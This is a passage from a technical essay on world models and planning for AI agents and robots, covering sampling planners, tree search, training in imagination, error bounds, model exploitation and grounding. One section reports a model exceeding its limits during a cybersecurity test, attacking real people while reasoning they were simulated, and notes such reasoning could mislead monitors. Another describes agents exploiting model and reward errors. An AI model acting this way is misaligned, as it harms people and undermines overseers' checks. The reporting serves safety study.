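Another approach is to sample whole sequences of actions and plan again after each step, which engineers call *model predictive control*. One common way to find a good sequence is the *cross-entropy method*, which V-JEPA 2-AC uses to control a robot arm:

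1. The planner draws 300 random sequences of six actions.
2. The world model predicts the result of each sequence, and the planner scores it.
3. The planner keeps the best 30 sequences and calculates their average and spread at each step.
4. It draws 300 new sequences around that average and repeats the process for 10 rounds.

*Model predictive path integral* control, or MPPI, uses every sequence instead of only the best ones, but gives more weight to those with higher scores. If sequence $i$ scores $R_i$, its weight is

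$$w_i = \frac{e^{R_i/\lambda}}{\sum_j e^{R_j/\lambda}},$$

where a smaller $\lambda$ concentrates the weight on the best sequences. Suppose a robot considers carrying a tray at 0.6, 1.0 or 1.4 metres per second, and the predicted results score 0.5, 1 and −1. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the weights are 27%, 72% and 1%, so the next round of sampling centres on 0.9 metres per second.

Averaging works badly when there are two separate good answers. If half of the best sequences go left around a chair and half go right, their average goes into the chair. Later rounds usually settle on one side, though not necessarily the better one.

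A more serious limitation is that a fixed sequence can't depend on what the robot sees along the way. For the robot waiter whose diner has a train to catch, hurrying is worth 7 on a dry floor and −5 on a wet one, while walking is worth 2.7 on either. If the robot can check the floor first, and checking lowers the value by 0.5, the best plan is to check, then hurry if the floor is dry and walk if it is wet. This plan is worth 0.75 × 7 + 0.25 × 2.7 − 0.5 = 5.4.

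A planner that compares fixed sequences can't represent this plan. It can only evaluate checking and then hurrying, which is worth 3.5, or checking and then walking, which is worth 2.2. Hurrying without checking is worth 4, so the robot never checks. Planning again after each step doesn't help, because the robot would have to check first. For the same reason, such a planner would assign no value to asking someone what they want.

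### Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) explores promising branches in more depth than others. *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* (Hao, Gu and colleagues, 2023) uses it in a method called Reasoning via Planning (RAP), in which one language model both proposes actions and predicts their results. Each iteration has four phases.

In the first phase, *selection*, the program starts from the present state and follows the tree to its edge. At each state $s$ it picks the action $a$ with the highest value of

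$$Q(s,a) + w\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(s)}{N(s,a)}}.$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the action's estimated future reward, $N(s)$ is the number of earlier visits to the state, $N(s,a)$ is the number of those visits in which the program tried this action, and $w$ sets the importance of exploration. Suppose the program has visited a state 10 times. It tried one action 8 times, with $Q = 0.6$, and another twice, with $Q = 0.4$. With $w = 1$, the first scores 1.14 and the second 1.47, so the program tries the second again despite its lower estimate.

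In *expansion*, the language model proposes several new actions at the edge of the tree and predicts the state that follows each. In *simulation*, the program continues from one of these states, choosing whichever action looks best at each step, until the task ends or the path reaches a depth limit. In *back-propagation*, the program uses the rewards from the whole path to update the estimate for every action along it.

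MCTS finds the best action if it runs for enough iterations, but a planner that can run only a few may abandon a good option because its first few steps look poor. RAP also predicts only one result for each proposed action, so its tree can't show that a tray carried in a hurry has a 20% chance of falling. Versions of MCTS for uncertain environments add a branch for each possible outcome, which makes the tree larger.

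Hao and colleagues tested RAP on Blocksworld, in which a program has to rearrange blocks into a given order. RAP solved 64% of the problems on average, while the same language model almost always failed when it reasoned step by step without search. Using RAP, an open model with 33 billion parameters beat GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model. Blocksworld has simple rules and every block is visible, which made it a favourable test for a language model acting as a simulator.

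The search still takes many predictions. *Chain-in-Tree* (2025) reduces the number of tokens RAP uses by controlling the search more tightly. However, because the language models were expensive, its Blocksworld test covered only 10 problems, too few to tell whether the savings reduce accuracy.

### Shorter horizons and subgoals

A planner can also stop early and use a value function to estimate everything after that point. If it looks $H$ steps ahead, it scores a sequence of actions as

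$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t r_t + \gamma^H V(s_H).$$

If the original robot waiter looked only one step ahead without the last term, it would wrongly hurry, because reaching the halfway point earns no reward.

TD-MPC2, a control program that Nicklas Hansen, Hao Su and Xiaolong Wang introduced in 2023, combines this idea with MPPI. By default, it samples 512 sequences in each of six rounds, and each sequence is only three steps long. That takes about 9,200 predictions per decision, which is practical because a small network predicts compressed states instead of images or text. A trained policy generates some of the sequences, so the search doesn't start from random movements alone.

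Errors in the value function matter less as the horizon gets longer. If the robot waiter overestimates the value of a state by 2, the score is wrong by 1.8 when that state is one step away and by 1.1 when it is six steps away.

A value function also makes it harder to reuse the world model when goals change. If the diner has a train to catch, for example, the halfway point is worth 3 instead of 10. A planner that still used the old value would walk, even though hurrying is now better. People also can't inspect the predicted events that a value function summarises, which was one of the main objections to reward models.

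Planning over *subgoals* also shortens the search. A chore of 12 steps with 10 actions at each has a trillion possible sequences, even if the result of every action is certain. If the robot instead chooses two intermediate states, from five candidates each, it can plan three stretches of four steps. There are 35 possible stretches with 10,000 sequences each, so it has to consider only 350,000 in total.

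*Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of world models that make their predictions in text, describes TheoryCoder, a system that plans on two levels. TheoryCoder searches over abstract actions, such as fetching an object, and works out the detailed movements only when it needs them.

The planner needs information about which subgoals the robot can reach. RS-JEPA's self-model supplied this in the drawer test, where the robot learned to move the cup first. The best route may also not pass through any of the candidate subgoals. A plan that lists only "clear the doorway" and "return to the charger" leaves out where the walking frame ends up, so an evaluator that reads the abstract plan could miss the danger.

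### Training a policy inside the model

An agent can avoid searching at run time by training its policy in the world model beforehand, as the Dreamer agents do. Starting from a recorded situation, the policy chooses an action and the world model predicts the next state and reward. This repeats for a fixed number of steps (15 in DreamerV3), and a value function estimates the reward after that. Training then makes an action more likely if its result was better than expected, and less likely if it was worse.

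To calculate the result of each step, Dreamer combines the imagined rewards with the value function's estimates:

$$R_t = r_t + \gamma\left[(1-\lambda)\,V(s_{t+1}) + \lambda R_{t+1}\right].$$

Here $\lambda$, which is unrelated to MPPI's $\lambda$, sets how much the calculation relies on the imagined future instead of the value function. Suppose the robot waiter's value function is still inaccurate and gives the halfway point a value of 6. In an imagined rollout, the robot walks from the kitchen and delivers the tray, earning 10. With $\lambda = 0.95$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the calculated value of walking is 0.9 × (0.05 × 6 + 0.95 × 10) = 8.8, close to the true value of 9. If the value function gave the kitchen only 5, training makes walking more likely.

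This moves the computation from each decision to a single period of training. If training takes 18 million imagined steps, it uses as many predictions as 1,000 decisions by the planner that improves 300 sequences. Afterwards, the agent only has to run its policy once per decision.

The agent loses the flexibility of planning in return. If its goals change, it has to practise again, and if it meets an unfamiliar situation, it cannot search for a plan. It also doesn't predict outcomes that a person or a guardrail could check before it acts. Developers could run the world model separately to produce those predictions, but that would use compute at run time again.

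Developers of language agents also train policies this way. Li and colleagues describe DreamGym, which trained web agents entirely on predicted states and rewards, and Simia, which uses one language model to simulate an environment and assign rewards. On a test of office tasks, training in Simia's simulation worked better than training in the real environment, possibly because the simulation gave more consistent feedback. Li and colleagues warn that agents can reach situations the simulator wasn't trained on, where its responses no longer match any real environment. Some developers limit this mismatch by storing the simulated state in a database, so that the language model can't change established facts during the simulation.

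*Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) leaves out the imagined practice too. During ordinary RL, the agent also learns to predict the observation that follows each action. This needs no extra data, because the record of each attempt already includes those observations. The training concentrates on steps where the agent was unsure what to do, and gives prediction more weight when the agent earns less reward. If a group of attempts earns 70% of the maximum reward, prediction gets a weight of 0.3.

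The method raised the success rate of a small language model from 70.0% to 77.9% on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-only simulation, and from 60.6% to 68.6% on the shopping benchmark WebShop. The gain on ALFWorld was smaller for a larger model trained with a better RL algorithm, which was already at 90.8% and rose only to 91.8%. These agents need no more compute to run than ordinary ones, but they learn to predict consequences without using the predictions to compare actions.

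### Lookahead for language agents

Web agents, which carry out tasks by clicking and typing on websites, have a particular reason to simulate actions, because a tree search on a real website has to go back after trying an action. *WebOperator* (2025) notes that an agent can't undo some actions, such as submitting a form or deleting an item, and that repeating earlier steps doesn't always restore the earlier state, because pages may change between visits.

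*Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced WebDreamer, an agent that simulates possible actions before carrying one out. A language model proposes several actions, discards irrelevant ones and describes how the page would change after each of the rest. It then scores each predicted result 1 if the task would be complete, 0.5 if it would be on track and 0 otherwise. The agent averages several scores for each action, carries out the best one, reads the real page and repeats the process.

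*Web Agents with World Models* (2024), by Hyungjoo Chae and colleagues, uses a similar loop, but with a smaller language model trained to predict how pages change. The model predicts only the differences between the old page and the new one, because most of a page usually stays the same after a click.

Both teams compared simulation with a tree search that explored resettable copies of websites. GPT-4o chose the actions in all of these tests.

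| Measure | No lookahead | Simulation | Tree search on the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on VisualWebArena | 17.6% | 23.6% | 26.2% |
| Time per shopping task on VisualWebArena | 88 seconds | 179 seconds | 786 seconds |
| Success on WebArena | 12.8% | 16.6% | 19.2% |
| Time per task on WebArena | Not reported | 140 seconds | 748 seconds |

Simulation therefore gave most of the benefit of tree search in about a fifth to a quarter of the time. In the WebArena comparison, tree search cost 6.8 times as much in language model fees, partly because it processed images as well as text. On live websites, where tree search wasn't possible, WebDreamer succeeded on 37% of 100 Online-Mind2Web tasks, compared with 26% without lookahead. GPT-4o is much weaker than the best models of late 2026, so the relative costs are more informative than these outdated success rates.

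Some of the improvement could come from considering several actions before choosing one. Gu and colleagues tested this by scoring the proposed actions without simulating their results, which gave only a small gain. Chae and colleagues ran a similar test on 200 tasks with a smaller model. The agent succeeded 18% of the time without predictions and 22% of the time with them, a difference of eight tasks. Poor predictions can be worse than none, as the agent succeeded only 17.5% of the time with predictions from a language model that had no special training, and 14.5% with those from a model trained to predict entire pages.

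WebDreamer worked best when it looked one step ahead. Looking two or three steps ahead was still better than not planning, but the simulated agent began to click on things that the predicted page didn't contain. As a result, all the options started to look reasonable and the scores no longer distinguished between them.

Simple text worlds allow deeper lookahead because they are easier to predict. Li and colleagues report that trained models predict single steps in ALFWorld with about 99% accuracy. *Imagine-then-Plan* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests several planners in ALFWorld, all using the same 8-billion-parameter language model to choose actions. Its own method first decides how many steps to look ahead, from zero to five, and imagines one future of that length. The agent then considers what went well or badly in that future before choosing a real action. The last column measures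 extra tokens on a scale from 0 (no lookahead) to 1 (always looking as far ahead as possible).

| Method | Success on ALFWorld | Extra tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Tree of Thoughts, a tree search over reasoning steps | 16.3% | 0.58 |
| MCTS | 25.0% | 0.39 |
| RAP | 28.6% | 0.42 |
| Imagine-then-Plan, without further training | 41.4% | 0.25 |

The advantage over the tree searches is large, but most of it may not come from predicting the future. Liu and colleagues also tested an agent that had no world model but used a similar amount of computation to propose several actions and select one. It succeeded 36.4% of the time, which leaves about 5 percentage points attributable to the predictions.

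A version that learned from expert examples and RL reached 88.6%, compared with 78.1% for a trained agent that chose among candidates without a world model. It took a median of 14.2 seconds per decision, including a median of 7.8 seconds for imagination. The slowest 1% of decisions took at least 45 seconds. On Liu and colleagues' hardware, the agent completed about 12 tasks an hour, although a typical ALFWorld task needs only eight steps.

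### Deciding when to plan

Since planning costs time and computation, an agent should ideally do it only when it is likely to help. Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025), in *Learning When to Plan*, express this as a comparison. An agent should make a new plan if

$$\mathbb{E}\left[V(\text{new plan}) - V(\text{old plan})\right] > C_{\text{tokens}} + C_{\text{latency}} + C_{\text{noise}}.$$

The three costs are computation, delay and the erratic behaviour that results from changing plans too often.

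For the household robot, moving the walking frame silently is worth 1.75 less than moving it and telling the owner. If simulating the move has a 10% chance of preventing this mistake, the simulation is worth 0.175. If the robot's worst possible mistake with a sock on the floor would lose 0.05, a simulation with the same chance of preventing it is worth 0.005. If running either simulation reduces the total value by 0.02, the robot should simulate moving the frame but not the sock. However, it has to recognise this difference before it simulates anything, and a robot that doesn't consider its owner's beliefs might treat the frame like the sock.

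Paglieri and colleagues tested how often agents should plan in Crafter, a simple game modelled on Minecraft, and in a maze-like search task. The agents wrote their plans in words and did not use a separate world model. Agents that planned every few steps did better than those that planned at every step or never. In the search task, the agents that planned at every step backtracked most often, which suggests that they kept changing their plans.

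Telling a language model to plan only when necessary didn't work reliably, so Paglieri and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters to decide when to plan. It first learned to imitate examples in which an agent planned at varying intervals, then improved through RL with a penalty for the length of its plans. It scored slightly higher than a 70-billion-parameter model without this training (0.387 against 0.379) and produced 85% fewer tokens. Without the examples, the planning agent trained with RL performed worse than one that never planned.

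Liu and colleagues also trained their agent to choose how far to look ahead. For each step in an expert's solution, they found which length of imagined future made the expert's action most likely, after subtracting a penalty for each extra imagined step, and used the results as training examples. They then used RL to train the agent to balance success against the amount of imagination it used. Without the RL stage, its success rate on ALFWorld fell from 88.6% to 71.4%.

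Crafter and ALFWorld pause while an agent thinks, so these experiments didn't have to account for delay. A real kitchen can change while a robot plans, and Gao and colleagues point out that the plan can be out of date before the robot starts to carry it out. In 14 seconds, a person walking at one metre per second could cross the room and leave. One solution is to act on the current plan while computing the next, and to let a faster controller make small corrections, such as tightening a slipping grip. The robot then has to decide when a new observation is important enough to interrupt the current plan.

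An agent given a simulator may use it poorly. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) gave a simulator to nine models that can interpret images, from the GPT, Llama and Qwen families. The models had to cross a frozen lake, find their way around a building, control a robot arm and push boxes in the puzzle game Sokoban. At each step they could act immediately or first try an action in the simulator. The simulator was an exact copy of the environment, so its predictions were always correct.

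Most of the models did worse on average with the simulator than without it, and only the GPT-5 family improved. In other tests, on questions about images, some models used a video generator as a simulator in fewer than 1% of cases. Across the study, the agents misused about 15% of the predictions they received. Some asked for an unhelpful simulation, some misread the result, and others ignored it in favour of their own reasoning. Larger GPT models used the simulator less than smaller ones, while the Llama models used it most but gained little.

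WebDreamer and Imagine-then-Plan avoid part of this problem because they either hard-code when to simulate and how to use the result, or train the agent to decide. Simulation is also easier to justify when a real trial takes a long time. Li and colleagues describe FOREAGENT, which helps automate machine-learning research. Testing one candidate solution can take hours, so the system first predicts which of two will perform better.

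## Why better prediction does not always give better action

Qian and colleagues found that even a perfect simulator helps only an agent that uses it well. In practice, models are imperfect, which creates three further problems. Small errors accumulate over a long forecast, training can favour accuracy on details that don't affect the decision, and planners tend to pick actions whose results the model overestimates.

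### How small errors accumulate

The *simulation lemma* limits how far errors in a world model can distort the value of a policy. Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh proved an early version in the late 1990s. In a common modern version, the model and the real world share the same states, the same discount factor $\gamma$ and the same rewards, which lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$. Only the transition probabilities differ. The L1 error adds up the absolute differences over all possible next states, and it must stay below some $\varepsilon$ for every state and action:

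$$\sum_{s'} \left| P(s' \mid s,a) - \hat{P}(s' \mid s,a) \right| \le \varepsilon.$$

The value of any policy $\pi$ in the model then differs from its real value by at most

$$\left| V^\pi(s) - \hat{V}^\pi(s) \right| \le \frac{\gamma\, \varepsilon\, R_{\max}}{2(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, the discount factor is 0.99 and the L1 error is 0.01. The highest possible value is then 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, and the bound is 49.5. An L1 error of 0.01 means that the model misplaces at most 0.5% of the probability at each step. It could therefore predict a wrong state, whose value may differ from the correct state's by up to 100, so one step contributes at most 0.99 × 0.005 × 100 = 0.495. The same error can occur at every later step, and the discounted steps have a total weight of 100, which gives 100 × 0.495 = 49.5.

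For example, suppose a robot receives a reward of 1 per step until it falls down the stairs, and nothing afterwards. If the real chance of a fall is 0.5% per step and the model predicts a zero chance, the model gives a value of 100 when the true value is 67. A more careful proof shows that this error of 33 is the largest possible with these figures, so the lemma's bound is somewhat loose.

The guarantee is even weaker for an agent that uses the model to choose a policy. The model might overestimate the value of the chosen policy and underestimate that of the best one, so the agent could fall short by twice the bound, or 99 out of 100. A shorter horizon tightens the bound considerably. With a discount factor of 0.9, the same transition error allows a value error of only 0.45 out of 10. Berdoz and Wattenhofer's guarantee for an AI that runs a government required such extreme accuracy because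 its error limit also depends on the horizon, shrinking with the sixth power of $1-\gamma$.

Errors in the reward add up more slowly. If a learned reward is wrong by at most 0.01 at each step, it adds at most 1 to the value error in this example. Learned rewards can be wrong by far more than that, especially in situations unlike their training data. *On Training in Imagination* (ArXivIQ, 2026) summarises work by Nadav Timor and colleagues, who separate the two sources of error and calculate how to divide a fixed budget between recording transitions and collecting reward judgements.

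The lemma also requires a small error for *every* state and action. Developers usually measure average error on recorded data, which can be low even when the model is badly wrong about something rare.

### Objective mismatch

Training usually makes a world model as accurate as possible on average, but an agent needs a model that leads it to good decisions. Researchers call this gap *objective mismatch*.

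Moving the walking frame without telling the owner caused a fall 2.4% of the time. Suppose one model estimates this chance at 0.5% and another at 5%. The first estimate is closer to the truth, but it gives the silent move a value of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, which is higher than the 0.35 for moving the frame and telling the owner. The second gives the silent move a value of −4, so the agent correctly rejects it. An error matters only if it changes which option has the highest value, and average accuracy doesn't measure that.

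*Learning from World Feedback* compared prediction error with crash rates in a simulated arena ten metres square. A robot had to get past eight fixed and four moving obstacles, which it detected with lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser beams. Four kinds of world model supplied predictions to the same planner. The most accurate model had half the prediction error of the least accurate, but the robot crashed in 12% of runs with the former and 14% with the latter. With the second most accurate model, it crashed in 38%. Giving one model 16 times as much training data cut its prediction error by 70% but reduced the crash rate only from 16% to 14%.

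Language agents face a similar problem when they learn to predict the text of the next observation. Opening a cupboard in a text game may produce a long list of objects, none of which the agent needs. In *Beyond Next-Observation Prediction* (Cai, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the agent chose what to learn about. Before each action, it listed three beliefs about how its environment worked and three open questions. A program retrieved relevant records from other attempts, and a larger language model used them to correct the beliefs and answer the questions. The agent then trained on the corrected beliefs and the answers.

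After this training and a little imitation of successful attempts, an agent with 1.5 billion parameters succeeded at 24.7% of household tasks in ALFWorld. It succeeded at 12.0% without any prediction training, and at only 3.1% after training on next observations. Further RL removed the harm from next-observation training. The agent trained that way then reached 76.8%, compared with 74.0% for the agent without prediction training and 83.1% for the first agent. Some of the first agent's advantage may come from the larger model that wrote the answers, since they could have included knowledge from that model.

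### Evidence from language agents

Studies from 2026 disagree about whether learning to predict makes a language agent act better. In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (June 2026), Alibaba's Qwen team trained language models on more than 10 million recorded interactions to predict what a terminal, search engine, phone or other digital environment would return after an action.

The team first used its largest model as a simulator for a separate agent to practise in. Practice in 4,000 simulated environments raised the agent's scores on two tests of everyday digital work from 65.4 to 69.7 and from 47.9 to 55.0. With a general-purpose language model as the simulator, the scores were 66.7 and 47.8, so in this case the better simulator produced the better agent.

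More realistic practice did not always make the agent better. Its score on an information-gathering test rose from 34.0 to 50.3 after it practised web search in invented worlds, where the simulator deliberately left the answers out of its search snippets. Practice on a live search engine raised the score to 45.6. Real snippets often contained the answer, so the agent that practised on them learned to open fewer pages. On tests of software tool use, plain simulation helped little or not at all. The agent improved clearly only when the team gave the simulator details of the hidden environment and told it to inject errors and withhold results.

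The team also trained a smaller model to predict environments and then used it as the agent. Its scores rose on all seven benchmarks, for example from 33.3% to 39.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests command-line work. The accuracy of its explicit predictions rose from 69.9% to 78.3%, and the team concluded that better prediction had caused the better performance. But comparing scores before and after training can't separate the effect of better prediction from the other effects of extra training.

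In *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (September 2026), Che, Yan and colleagues tested this question by training a 7-billion-parameter model with rewards for predictions that resembled the real next observation. In one control, they rewarded resemblance to a real observation from a different moment, so the agent learned the wrong consequences. In another, they set each reward at random, as if by coin flip. The table shows the results on ALFWorld when the agent could see a list of permitted actions.

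| Training | Correct predictions | Success in one attempt | Tasks solved at least once in 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 11.5% | 56.2% |
| Correct observations | 57.0% | 37.3% | 83.9% |
| Mismatched observations | 27.3% | 34.6% | 83.2% |
| Random rewards | 52.8% | 30.4% | 87.2% |

Training on the wrong consequences kept about 89% of the improvement in single-attempt success, even though it made predictions much worse. Without the list of actions, correct observations gave 9.0% success, lower than mismatched observations (14.5%) or random rewards (14.3%).

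With each of the three kinds of training, the agent considered alternative actions more often. The share of steps it spent repeating itself fell from 25% to between 2% and 3%, and the share that produced no valid action fell from 63% to between 14% and 20%. An agent that starts out this weak can improve a great deal without learning anything true about its environment.

The Qwen team's agent was already much more capable, so avoiding simple mistakes of this kind probably explains less of its improvement. The two studies' results therefore conflict less than their explanations do. Repeating the Qwen team's training with mismatched observations would be the most direct way to settle which explanation is right.

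### Valuing each predicted change

A method called WM-PPO, from November 2026, uses predictions differently. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* describes how it works:

1. At each step, the agent proposes four actions and carries out one.
2. A world model predicts the next observation for each distinct proposal.
3. A value function, trained on the results of real attempts, estimates the chance of eventual success from each predicted state.
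4. Training makes the agent more likely to propose the action with the highest estimate.
5. In separate attempts, the agent returns to an earlier step, tries a different action and plays on to the end. These real results determine how much weight the training gives to the estimates.

The average of the four estimates also helps train the value function. After training, the agent acts without the world model. The table compares WM-PPO with ordinary PPO and with versions that change one part of the method.

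| Training | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 63.5% | 39.3% |
| PPO, plus learning to predict next observations | 85.4% | 35.6% |
| PPO with the extra real attempts | 78.5% | 40.8% |
| Actions compared by a learned score, without predictions | 84.4% | 46.1% |
| Actions compared by predicted results, world model frozen early | 76.3% | 38.7% |
| Actions compared by predicted results, world model kept up to date | 88.4% | 47.2% |
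| Full WM-PPO | 87.5% | 52.9% |

ScienceWorld, a set of simple text-based science tasks, is the harder test. Learning to predict next observations didn't help there, which fits the results of Che and colleagues. Valuing the predicted changes helped as long as the world model kept learning.

Better predictions also directly improved the agent's success rate. In a preliminary experiment on ALFWorld, an agent that took the most common of its four proposals succeeded 56.9% of the time. Choosing by the value of the predicted results raised this to 61.7% with an untrained world model and 66.4% with a trained one. Using the real results instead of predictions raised the success rate to 70.4%.

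Another test checked whether extra training alone could explain the improvement. One round of training towards the actions with the best predicted results raised success from 57.1% to 65.3%. The same amount of training towards the most common proposals left success at 56.9%.

These results don't contradict those of Che and colleagues, who tested prediction as a training exercise and never had the agent compare predicted results. The studies suggest that accurate predictions help most when the agent uses them to compare actions. The evidence for WM-PPO comes from only one small language model and two text environments that can replay earlier steps exactly. WM-PPO used about three to four times as much computing time as PPO for a similar number of real steps.

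### Model exploitation

The third problem gets worse as a planner compares more plans, because simply choosing the highest estimate favours plans that the model overrates. Suppose every plan has a true value of 0, and the model's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. A planner that picks the highest-rated of 10 plans will overrate its choice by about 1.5 on average, and one that picks from 300 plans will overrate its choice by about 2.9.

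Ha and Schmidhuber's controller exploited a game in which the imagined monsters never fired. In some systems, the agent can exploit the predicted reward as well as the predicted state. DreamerV3 learns to predict both, and *When the World Model Lies* (Khassanov, 2026) reports imagined rewards 50 times higher than real ones in a sparse-reward maze task.

Reward models have the same weakness, which a world model can reduce but not remove. Something must still score the predicted outcomes, so an agent can now exploit errors in both the predictor and the evaluator. Suppose a reward model that scores plans without a forecast of their consequences wrongly approves 5% of harmful plans. A world model might fail to predict the harm in 1% of cases, and an evaluator given a correct forecast might wrongly approve another 1%. About 2% of harmful plans would then be approved instead of 5%. But if the planner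 considers 100 harmful plans and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one is approved falls only from 99% to 87%.

A world model's errors are easier to correct than a reward model's, because acting on a wrong prediction reveals the mistake. If a robot predicts that a tray will stay balanced and it falls, the robot gets a new training example without anyone having to judge its behaviour. A reward model that overrates flattery stays uncorrected until someone notices and provides new judgements.

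WM-PPO shows how much this correction can matter. Late in training on ScienceWorld, the comparisons it rated clearest favoured the action with the better real result 88% to 93% of the time. With a frozen world model, the figure was 53% to 64%, because the agent kept reaching situations the model hadn't learned about.

A world model therefore turns the problem into one that developers can reduce, as long as the agent can try its plans often and safely. If a plan could cause permanent harm, a correction made after trying it would come too late.

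### Uncertainty and danger

Developers often try to limit exploitation by having the model estimate its own uncertainty. A common measure of uncertainty is how much several separately trained models disagree. *WIMLE* (Aghabozorgi, Moazeni and colleagues, 2026) lists overconfident predictions among the reasons agents with world models often do worse than expected, along with accumulating errors and models that blend several possible outcomes into one.

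*Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) used disagreement to remove unreliable imagined experience from training and to send the agent towards situations it could learn from. This method did better than earlier ones in simulated driving, robot control and video games.

The robot arena study instead used uncertainty as a warning of danger. The planner penalized any route on which the model was uncertain, and crashes became more common. Three other warning signals reduced crashes. The last column gives the chance that a signal ranks a dangerous state above a safe one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

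| Penalty based on | Runs with a crash | Chance of ranking danger correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 26% | – |
| The model's uncertainty | 34% | 0.60 |
| A predictor trained on past crashes | 14% | 0.97 |
| Estimated time until a collision | 11% | Not reported |
| Distance to the nearest obstacle | 1% | 1.00 |

The correlation between uncertainty and closeness to an obstacle was only 0.11, and near moving obstacles it was slightly negative. Once the lidar had detected an obstacle, the model could predict its movement confidently, so uncertainty was low where a crash was likely. The penalty pushed the robot away from open areas that the model found hard to predict and towards narrow gaps.

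The results apply only to a simulated robot that can't see everything and for which a few centimetres separate safety from a crash. *Learning from World Feedback* acknowledges that uncertainty is a more sensible guide when the agent sees the whole state and penalties change gradually. It recommends checking any warning signal against real outcomes before a planner relies on it.

### Keeping reward models that learn from outcomes

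The best signal in the arena was the distance to an obstacle, which almost defines a crash. No sensor provides a similar signal for most harms to people, such as how close a remark is to deceiving someone. The 14% result from the trained predictor is therefore more relevant to those harms. This predictor was a small network that learned from about 50,000 steps, labelled by whether a crash followed, and then scored each state and action.

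This is a good reason to keep reward models that learn from outcomes, even in an agent that has a world model. WM-PPO also depends on one, since its value function learns from real successes and failures. On ALFWorld, comparing actions by a learned score alone came within about four percentage points of comparing them by predicted results, and on ScienceWorld it came within about one. The world model was more useful when two actions led to different real results and the estimates were far apart. In those cases, it favoured the successful action 85% of the time on ScienceWorld, compared with 76% for the learned score.

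A model that learns from outcomes needs examples of the outcome it is meant to prevent. A simulated robot can crash thousands of times, but few records of falls involve a robot that moved a walking frame. For common, measurable harms, a model trained on outcomes probably works better. A world model is more useful for harms that are too rare or too serious to collect examples of, though its forecasts of those harms are the hardest to check.

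### A correct answer that does not guide the action

An agent can also correctly state an action's consequences and still take it. In July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions against real people during a cybersecurity test run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model exceeded the intended limits in nine of 43 runs, with internet access on and the usual cybersecurity safeguards off.

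Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the test in simulation. The model often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. During the task, it often reasoned on invalid grounds that the people were part of the simulation. The problem was especially prominent in Mythos 5, but models from other companies produced similar results.

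It is unclear whether the model ignored a correct prediction or made a wrong one while working on the task. Either way, developers who tested its knowledge of consequences only by asking direct questions would have overestimated how safely it would act.

A separate guardrail could check directly, before every action, whether the action would cause harm, and block it if so. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, predictions that agents could treat as advice had little effect, which gives some support for making such a check compulsory. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that invalid justifications could also make monitoring harder. A guardrail that read the agent's reasoning might let a harmful action through because the agent claimed that nobody real was involved, so it may be safer to give the guardrail only the proposed action and independent evidence about who would be affected.

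## Whether the model's predictions are grounded in the world

A guardrail that checks proposed actions is only as good as the connection between its world model and the world, which researchers call *grounding*. They use the word to mean several things, including that the model's internal states represent real things, such as a walking frame, that the model stays consistent in situations unlike its training data, and that it correctly predicts the consequences of actions the agent itself chooses. A model can be grounded in one of these senses but not another. The last sense matters most for an agent that acts among people, and researchers have rarely tested it.

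### Reference

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked whether someone who knew no Chinese could learn it from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Each definition would lead only to more unfamiliar characters. Harnad argued that a program that manipulates symbols by rules is in the same position. People can interpret its output, but the meaning they find in it is "parasitic on the meanings in our heads", a phrase quoted in *An Essay concerning machine understanding* (2024).

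Harnad proposed solving this *symbol grounding problem* by connecting some symbols to perception. As *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) explains, a system would turn sensory input into representations that resemble the input, then reduce these to the features that identify a category. Words attached to such categories would form a basic vocabulary, and the system could define other words by combining them. A robot that recognised cups and handles through its camera could learn "mug" from a description.

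Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a language model can't learn meaning from the form of language alone, because meaning depends on speakers' intentions and on the world outside the text. Salman, Halgamuge and Susnjak (2026), in *Resource Constraints and Performance in Agentic AI Systems*, apply this argument to agents. A language model may propose an action without a reliable representation of the current situation, the action's preconditions or its effects.

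Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that some language models can refer to the world without a body or a camera. They rely on philosophical theories in which an internal state refers to something because of its causal history. In their view, RLHF can provide a suitable history, since people reward answers partly for being right about the world, and adding images is neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. They do not claim that such models understand what they say.

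Learning from prediction errors could give a model a similar history. If a robot predicts that a walking frame is by the bed and its camera shows the frame in the doorway, the error changes the model, so the model's state comes to depend on the real frame. The connection to people's beliefs is less direct, because the robot can correct its estimates of those beliefs only through what people say and do.

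But a model's internal state can refer to something and still be wrong about it, just as a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high still measures temperature. A state that refers to the walking frame, for example, can place it in the wrong room. Even if philosophers settled whether a model's states refer to the world, developers would still not know whether to rely on its forecasts.

### A street map learned from taxi routes

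A common test of a model's consistency checks whether its next prediction is possible. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows that passing this test can prove little. It describes a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A program that picks columns at random uses no information about the board, yet more than 99% of its moves are legal because the columns are rarely full.

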